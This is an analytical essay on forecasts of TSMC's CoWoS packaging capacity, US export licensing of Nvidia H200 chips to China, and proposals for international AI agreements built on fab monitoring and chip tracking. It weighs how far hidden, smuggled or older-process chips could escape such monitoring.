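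Epoch AI's four year-end ranges, for 2023 to 2026, are identical to those in the post, which marks the last two as estimates. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 therefore also began as a forecast, made a year ahead. One forum member replied at the time that TSMC would probably exceed the numbers.

TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) appeared in the same month and gives similar figures. It summarises an article in the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, which attributes the figures to unnamed institutional investors. TrendForce's news desk works separately from its researchers, so the figures are not a TrendForce estimate, although citing them to "TrendForce" implies that they are.

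The TrendForce item and the newsletter probably share a source. Both mention the same permit, estimate that AP8, a former display factory in Tainan, has floor space for 40,000–50,000 wafers a month, and add that TSMC is unlikely to use all of it for CoWoS. A later DIGITIMES report, cited by Tom's Hardware, puts AP8 alone at more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. If that is right, the assumption about AP8 may be one reason the forecasts were low.

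Other forecasts have similarly indirect origins. TechSpot relayed a 2024 report about TSMC's talks with equipment suppliers, and TechPowerUp relayed the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, which cited supply-chain sources. Wccftech wrote only that capacity was "said to be" at a certain level. SemiMedia's *TSMC’s CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) credits "industry sources". DIGITIMES, however, based its 2025 forecast on its own research.

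TrendForce's 2026 figure comes from a newspaper that again cites institutional investors. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported that Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000. Two weeks earlier, TrendForce had relayed a range with the same endpoints, which may be a coincidence. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) takes its figure from TechNews.

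| Published | Where | End of 2025 (wafers a month) | End of 2026 (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TechSpot | – | 140,000–150,000 |
| October 2024 | TechPowerUp | 80,000 | – |
| Late 2024 | Wccftech | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| December 2024 | Nenni | 65,000–75,000 | 90,000–110,000 |
| February 2025 | SemiMedia | 75,000–80,000 | – |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | about 70,000 | 88,000 |
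| June 2026 | TrendForce | – | 120,000–140,000 |
| July 2026 | TechNews | – | 140,000 |
| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | – | 130,000 |

(Some of these sources give a figure for "2026" without specifying the end of the year. The 70,000 for DIGITIMES follows from the 26% growth it expected in 2026.)

Forecasts for 2026 range from 88,000 to 150,000. The highest, made in 2024, are closer to the latest estimates than the more cautious forecasts made later. Readers would have struggled to pick the better source in advance, because Wccftech's 2026 figure now looks good but its 2025 figure was probably about 20,000 too high. All the mid-2026 figures are above Epoch AI's range.

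No published study seems to compare past CoWoS forecasts with what TSMC built. TSMC has not published the outcome, so a researcher could only compare old estimates with newer ones. TSMC publishes growth rates, but they are of limited help. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported the company's plan in May 2024. Starting from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 60% a year leads to 53,000–66,000 at the end of 2026, less than most analysts think TSMC had at the end of 2025. TSMC's newer figure is growth of 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which multiplies capacity by about 19, but TSMC has not disclosed its 2022 capacity. A starting level of 8,000 wafers a month would lead to about 150,000 in 2027, and one of 11,000 would lead to about 208,000.

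In June 2025, DIGITIMES considered a shortage of CoWoS-type packaging in 2026 relatively unlikely. But in July 2026, TSMC's chairman called capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). DIGITIMES had based both its shortage forecast and its low capacity figure on the expectation that Nvidia's growth would slow. TSMC builds for the orders it expects, so a forecast of its capacity depends partly on a forecast of demand.

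If capacity grows steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over 2026, instead of to 100,000, the year's total is 1.2 million wafers instead of 1.02 million. The extra 180,000 wafers would be enough for about 2.2 million chips of the two-die design in the earlier worked example, and are nearly half of the 377,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia for all of 2025. Epoch AI's published component shares stop at the end of 2025, so the 2026 range has not affected them.

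### When sources agree because they share an input

Epoch AI supports its 2025 estimates partly by comparing them with SemiWiki's. Epoch AI puts Google at 13% of CoWoS demand and AMD at 8.6%, while SemiWiki puts them at 13% and 8%. The SemiWiki percentages appear in the same forum post as the capacity figures, with Google's 13% listed under Broadcom. The comparison has some value because Epoch AI calculates each company's wafer use from separate sales data, but it cannot test the figure for total capacity. If both sources divide by the same total and that total is 20% too low, both sets of shares will be too high by the same factor and will still agree.

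The memory estimates have a related weakness. Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market in a quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by Counterpoint's estimate of that supplier's market share. If the supplier's revenue is $5 billion, the market is $10 billion at a 50% share but $8.3 billion at 60%. Counterpoint presumably needed its own estimate of the market to calculate the share, so the result depends on a number that Epoch AI cannot inspect. Epoch AI acknowledges that the shares may be inaccurate and has more confidence in its annual totals, which are close to a market size that the memory maker Micron has published.

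### A licensing rule that refers to capacity

Since January 2026, US export policy has depended explicitly on foundry capacity. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case review. The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, requires the exporter to certify several things and provide supporting data:

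- The exports will not delay any order from US customers for the exporter's advanced chips.
- They will not divert "global foundry capacity" that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- The computing power of the chips sent to China will be no more than half that of the same product shipped to US customers.

The exporter can show from its own shipment records that it meets the 50% limit. The condition on foundry capacity is much harder to verify because it depends on what the foundries would otherwise have made, and the rule sets no method for estimating that. It is also unclear whether the condition covers packaging, because the rule refers to chips of a "similar node", a term for logic manufacturing. In 2025, however, CoWoS packaging and memory were scarcer than 5 nm wafers. The condition on delayed orders would cover a packaging shortage indirectly.

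Licence records allow a rough test of the capacity condition. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips, and 879,868 were approved. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says the approvals took place within six months. It was not clear how many of the approved chips had reached China.

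If all the approved chips were H200s, they would need about 34,000 CoWoS wafers, at 27 packages per wafer and a 95% packaging yield. That is about 3% of 2026 capacity, whether the total is 1.02 or 1.2 million wafers. All 3.4 million would need about 133,000 wafers, or 11–13%. The two capacity totals differ by 180,000 wafers, which is more than either amount, so nobody could detect a diversion of this size by subtracting known uses from total capacity. Some exported chips would also not use new capacity, because Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

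Using three per cent of capacity could still delay American orders if TSMC's lines were full. Finding out whether it did would require Nvidia's order book and TSMC's production schedule, which are not public. The bureau's rule allows it to check certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it is unclear how thoroughly it has done so. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Their accounts do not show that any certification was false.

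### How the counters can reply

Epoch AI and others who use these figures publish ranges and run their models across them, which is better than quoting a single number, but the ranges need to be wide enough. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 extends only 10% either side of its midpoint, about the same as its range for the end of 2023, even though the 2026 range was a forecast two years ahead and the 2023 range described the past. A range of 88,000–150,000 would have reflected the disagreement better.

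Analysts can also compare estimated capacity with chip sales. Around the turn of 2025, the chips sold would have used almost all of the estimated CoWoS capacity. True capacity can hardly have been much lower than estimated unless the sales figures are also wrong, but it could have been higher and still fit those figures. Comparisons with banks' estimates are less useful because the banks don't publish their methods. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's chips. Epoch AI suspects that the bank's figure includes other customers' chips but cannot confirm it.

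The most convincing reply is that governments don't have to rely on published figures. TSMC must know how many CoWoS wafers it processes for each customer, and Nvidia knows which orders are late. The H200 rule already makes exporters supply data as a condition of a licence, and a government could ask for monthly production records in the same way. But that duty falls on the exporter, so American officials would need cooperation from TSMC or Taiwan to check Nvidia's account against the factory's records. Huawei and SMIC do not apply for these licences, so the rule gives officials no production data from either company.

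## The case for building AI agreements on fab monitoring

Several researchers have proposed an international agreement, much more ambitious than the H200 rule, under which inspectors would monitor the plants that make AI chips and then track every chip.

Supporters of fab monitoring argue that training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and that only a few plants can make those chips. If each plant records every chip it makes, inspectors can later check that each chip is where its owner says it is. Data and algorithms would be harder to limit because people can copy both without leaving much trace.

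### From a register of chips to a monitored fab

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early system for checking that nobody trains a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records.

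Sampling keeps the work manageable. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number of chips to examine:

chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N)

Here *N* is the number of chips on the register, *M* is the number that a violation would need, and *p* is the desired chance of picking at least one of those. If the register lists 20 million chips and a prohibited training run needs 10,000, examining about 4,600 gives a 90% chance of picking at least one that took part. But inspectors can only pick chips on the register, so a state that secretly acquired another 10,000 could train on those and pass every inspection. Shavit therefore wanted the countries that produce chips to account for each one from the start.

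Most of Baker's report is about how governments have verified nuclear treaties, but an appendix adapts their methods to chips. The appendix covers three ways a state could make chips secretly.

| Way to make chips secretly | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| A declared fab reports too little output | Instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
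| A declared fab runs undeclared machines | Inspections, comparison of the building with its declared design, checks on purchases and deliveries |
| A state builds an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites |

Baker wrote the appendix to show that inspectors could rely mainly on methods that governments have already accepted for nuclear sites, not to recommend this particular system. Nobody has tried these methods in a fab, and a later section works out how many chips could escape the inspectors' count.

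The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant amount of material from a declared facility. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that these inspections missed. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones. An agreement that covered only declared fabs would have the same weakness, although a fab is probably harder to hide.

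*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among ten ways of detecting violations. It suggests that inspectors could check unfinished chips for any security features that an agreement required. They could also put an upper limit on a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. In 2025, however, the four largest designers' AI chips used about a tenth of the world's 3–5 nm wafers, so a limit based on machines would have been roughly ten times actual AI chip output.

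Recording each chip when it is made may be the easiest part of fab monitoring. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, the blogger nacicankaya describes an industry standard for identifying dies. While a die is still on the wafer, the fab burns a code into it by blowing microscopic fuses. The code typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone trying to cheat could corrupt the code by blowing more fuses, but could not easily change it into another chip's code because a blown fuse cannot be restored.

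The post infers from this practice that TSMC must have a record of every AI chip it has made, but cites no statement from the company. It proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short string calculated from all the codes. The string would not reveal the codes, but changing any entry in the record would produce a different string. This would expose tampering after publication, but not chips that TSMC had left out beforehand. Because the codes identify dies rather than finished chips, the packaging plant would have to record which dies it had joined to make a chip with two logic dies. The record also would not show where the chips went.

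### What the 2025 draft agreement asks of chip plants

The most detailed legal text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as an extinction risk. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what some leading models had used by 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

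Under Article VI, the technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might be making AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant whose output the coalition could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its arrangements. If a monitored plant closed or switched to other products, the body would oversee the change before monitoring ended.

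The draft also sets out how a new chip would reach a registered site:

1. Monitoring begins at the fab and continues until someone installs the chip in a declared data centre.
2. Before any transfer, the government concerned gives the technical body at least 14 days' notice and waits for its approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
3. The government adds the chip to its register, which lists the location, type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
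4. If the chip breaks, it still counts as a working chip until the technical body has certified its destruction.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, 16 H100s have the computing power of only about four average new Nvidia chips.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Even a sale between members would need the executive council's approval, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China. The council could also cap annual chip production to keep members from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

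The draft is much more precise about data centres than about fabs. It leaves the definition of a chip production facility, and the methods for monitoring one, to unwritten annexes. Article VI does not require a fab to declare its wafer starts, yield or scrapped dies, though inspectors would need those figures to check how many chips it had made.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips easily by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication circuits. But a logic die has no high-bandwidth memory attached until it reaches the packaging plant, so inspectors at the fab would have to identify it from its design, which is among the most sensitive information there. This is a good reason to monitor packaging as well as fabrication.

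The commentary also says that most AI chips come from TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. That is out of date, because the newest AI chips use 3 nm or 2 nm and TSMC is adding fabs. The number of plants would still be small enough to monitor, but it would keep growing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has a separate supply chain, which would need its own inspectors.

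### Tracking chips instead of data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that intelligence agencies probably can't find every large data centre. This makes monitoring fabs more important. Suppose a prohibited training run needs 100,000 H100s. A single site would be difficult to hide, but a state could divide the chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

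The evidence mostly supports the view that small data centres are hard to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to cooling. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a small building, while a 1 MW site can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

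A 6 MW site falls between the sizes in that test, but newer chips would need less power to do the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, so after two years a site with the same computing power would draw only about 2.3 MW. However, the test covered very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Dividing a cluster among 20 sites gives less protection than the small size of each site suggests, because the state would have to hide all of them. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that none was found would be 12%. At 5% each, it would be 36%. Every extra site also needs staff, any of whom might reveal it.

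The evidence that a state could train one model across many hidden sites is weaker. Google reported training Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so the technique works for very large models, but Google had its own fast network between the sites. A secret project would have to build similar links, which might attract attention, or use methods that exchange data less often. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, researchers had shown such methods mainly in small experiments. MIRI's draft treats the threat as real and would restrict research on training outside monitored facilities.

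In the longer run, the argument may not depend on distributed training. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 5,000 in less than three years, and one hidden site would be enough to train it.

They give two further reasons to focus on chips. In 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use, so inspectors checking all medium and large data centres would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, some of which would run classified government networks. By their count, chip production takes place in fewer than 20 advanced fabs. They think that tracking the EUV machines these fabs need could prevent secret production for years. However, SMIC already makes AI chips without EUV machines.

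Scher and Thiergart would still look for secret data centres, but would not rely on finding them. A diverted chip is hard to find because it looks much like other computer hardware. The argument for monitoring fabs is that inspectors can record a new chip there before anyone has had a chance to hide it.

### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Three are by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Scher and colleagues. The other five, all from 2025, are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues (a later work than Baker's nuclear study). The table shows which measures on new chips Koopmanschap and Barten find in each proposal.

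| Proposal | Fab inspections | Production tracking | Register of chip locations | Production caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| Aguirre | no | yes | yes | no |
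| Baker and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Miotti and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |

Only three of the proposals include fab inspections, while six include some form of production tracking. The two categories overlap. MIRI's draft is marked "no" for inspections even though it provides for monitoring at the plants, and MIRI hopes in its commentary that Taiwan will accept on-site inspectors. A government that tracked production without sending anyone to the fab would have to trust figures from the manufacturer or the state where the fab is.

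Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controlling new chips is feasible with today's supply chain. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. They also expect this control to work fairly well if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, since inspectors would record each chip individually. Hidden data centres, however, would then be much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might already be able to hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

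Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis is less independent support for MIRI's draft than it seems, because they borrow the draft's three-part structure and its rule that untracked plants must stop. They treat the resulting system as technically sufficient without testing it against a state that cheats at the fab. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and how the United States and China would check each other.

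Halting production is a real fallback, but how practical it is depends on the country where the plant is. If China refused to close a SMIC fab, other countries could only apply pressure, for example by withholding equipment. In Taiwan, a halt would be very expensive, since AI accelerators brought TSMC more than $20 billion in 2025 by its own account. A halt would also still require inspectors because, as Scher and colleagues point out, someone would have to check that the plants were making only non-AI chips.

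### Why a state might admit inspectors

Chipmakers have good reason to restrict access to their fabs. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2 nm process. According to nacicankaya, investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC's screens. An inspector working for a rival government might have similar opportunities.

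Baker answers that states have accepted comparable risks before. They let IAEA inspectors and cameras near uranium centrifuges whose designs were secret. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. Host countries escorted inspectors and examined their equipment on arrival, and some agreements barred cameras from sending live pictures abroad. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated leaks of its inspection data since 1970, which is encouraging, though the agency was reporting on itself.

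Inspectors could also stay outside the building. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor the exits of certain plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray them. Monitoring a fab's exits this way would protect its secrets better than indoor inspections but reveal less, because thousands of logic dies would fit in a car, while a missile needs a large vehicle.

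Baker's history suggests that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would object most to inspections, because each dominates a stage of the AI chip supply chain. Countries were more reluctant to accept inspections at the stage of the nuclear supply chain that they dominated, and the main uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. States without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers eased this concern by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could similarly open the fabs on their own territory to inspection on the same terms as Taiwan.

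The cost might be acceptable too. Baker roughly estimates that, relative to the size of the world economy, the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be similar to or lower than that of nuclear inspections. But this assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher, and TSMC's lines have no spare capacity.

Under MIRI's draft, members could keep making and buying AI chips, but a plant that refused monitoring would have to close. This gives owners a strong incentive to accept inspection, because the risk to trade secrets would look smaller than the risk of closure. The threat works only if the United States and China are prepared to carry it out. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to halt AI development.

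They therefore suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter ones later. Nuclear inspections developed similarly. The IAEA's earliest system covered only research reactors, and governments would have regarded short-notice inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections, dozens of states agreed to much broader access. Baker thinks an early, limited system for AI would likewise make it easier to expand inspections when the political will arises, which may not be until after a serious failure.

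Taiwan would be the most difficult case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. It does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows the IAEA to inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its fabs. But their draft would make China one of the two initial members of the council that oversees the technical body, with a veto over its decisions. Taiwan would therefore open its most valuable factories to inspectors who answered partly to a government that claims the island as its territory.

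## The case that too much computing power would escape fab monitoring

Even if Taiwan, China and every other government with a leading fab admitted inspectors, the inspectors would record only the chips made after they arrived. A state could still use chips it already had, smuggle new ones, make slower ones on older machines or try to build a fab in secret. One test of these routes is whether each could supply 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

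### Chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's tally of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, which left 3.36 million with "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

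The "chips" in this tally are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, which would be 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of 550,000 for the AI developer xAI and 852,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave gives 15.7 million. A million hidden H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

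Epoch AI calculates the untraced remainder by subtracting known owners' chips from estimated sales. The remainder therefore includes every buyer too small to have its own entry, and is not evidence of a secret stockpile. Many of these buyers are "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and others are research laboratories or firms that run their own servers. Tesla alone disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

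The remainder also includes errors in the estimates. In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed better figures. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is 0.05% of the tally, so no subtraction of this kind could reveal it or rule it out.

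Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million. Some chips are not in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming installation takes three months. Chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling towers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so that stock would be enough for 60 clusters of 10,000 chips.

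The tally is also a year old. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's output in 2026 is 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole stock at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

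Advocates of monitoring can reply that this growth makes old chips less important. A million hidden chips would have been 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 but only 2% a year later. That is reassuring if the worry is that a cheater would overtake everyone else, but less so if a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in itself. An agreement that capped production would also stop the hidden share from shrinking.

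Koopmanschap and Barten reply more convincingly that inspectors who track all new chips need to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. After that the hidden stock shrinks, because AI hardware generally lasts only several years. This is a strong reason to begin early, while there are fewer chips to hide. If owners failed to declare 2% of their chips, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would have been hidden at the end of 2025, and about a million would be hidden at the end of 2026.

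### Smuggled chips

The chips most likely to stay hidden are probably those that entered China in breach of US export controls, since the importers have already concealed them from one government. There is no official count of these chips, and senators were still pressing Nvidia's chief executive for numbers in December 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

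Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It would account for a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with "other" owners, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's largest customers.

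The estimate combines two models, one of which starts at the point where chips leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or went to China, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In the first case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

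Epoch AI discounts these allegations, since some may be false or exaggerated, and then scales the result up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that journalists and officials have detected a quarter of the total. At that rate, the undiscounted allegations would imply 1.1 million. After discounting, the median estimate is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the weakest support. Epoch AI bases it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10% to 80%, which changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

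The other model starts from sales in China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have talked to the sellers. It multiplies the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who did not use a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

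Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. The models share some cases and both depend on what reporters found, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other published estimates are similar but add little support. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI took its vendor model from the same think tank. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which may be Epoch AI's own, since Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips.

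Customs data provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference paid for the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents passed through Malaysia alone. A smuggling total below Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 therefore seems unlikely, although some of the difference may have innocent causes.

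Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, the alleged total falls by nearly 40%. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

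*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, gives a higher total of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the server and network draw 1,472 W. If the 1.5 GW is measured that way, it equals about a million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. This total is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it may include chips smuggled in 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes routes that were still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

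The advocates answer that all of this happened without a register. The smugglers in the known cases were mostly middlemen who bought servers legally and resold them, and nobody had to track a chip after its sale. Tracking each chip to a declared data centre, as MIRI's draft requires, would probably stop most of the known schemes. But counting the chips could be difficult. In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia needed more than one attempt to account for its own products at a customer it knew well. Tracking would also do nothing about the chips already smuggled, which at Epoch AI's median estimate would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

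### Chips made on older processes

A state that could not get new chips from a monitored fab might make them without EUV machines. DUV light is too coarse to print the smallest features of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so the fab divides the pattern among several masks and exposes the same layer repeatedly. The extra steps cost money and create more chances for defects. The chip also does less work per watt because its transistors are larger than those on newer nodes.

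Nvidia's products give a rough idea of the penalty. TSMC made the A100 on a 7 nm process and the V100 on a 12 nm process of the 14 nm class, both without EUV. The logic dies of the V100, A100 and H100 are almost the same size, so about 60 of any one type fit on a wafer. The table assumes the yields from the earlier worked example (two-thirds for dies and 95% for packages), which gives 38 chips per wafer. It also uses Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

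| | H100 (5 nm class) | A100 (7 nm) | V100 (12 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 312 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Rated power | 700 W | 400 W | 300 W |
| Chips to match 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 31,700 | 79,100 |
| Logic wafers | 263 | 834 | 2,080 |
| Power of the whole site | 14 MW | 25 MW | 47 MW |

The wafers would not be much of an obstacle. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month could process enough for the A100s in under three days and enough for the V100s in about six. If only 20% of the dies worked, the V100s would take 6,900 wafers, still less than a month's output. A government could afford these wafers, which would cost about $120 million even at $17,500 each, the price of a 5 nm wafer. It could also afford the additional 33 MW of electricity, which would cost around $23 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

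Speed and memory are bigger problems. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so 79,100 slow V100s need many more connections than 10,000 fast H100s and spend more of their time waiting. The A100 and H100 each have five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the V100 has four. The A100s would need about 158,000 stacks and the V100s 316,000, compared with 50,000 for the H100s. A shortage of memory could stop such a project long before it ran out of wafers.

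These figures somewhat overstate the penalty of the older process because the H100 also has a better design. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950 without EUV, and the chip has about half an H100's computing power from roughly the same area of logic silicon as an A100. About 20,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 88 such clusters. An agreement that monitored only plants with EUV machines would miss nearly all of this production. (Even inspectors at SMIC would miss any dies that Huawei still had from TSMC.)

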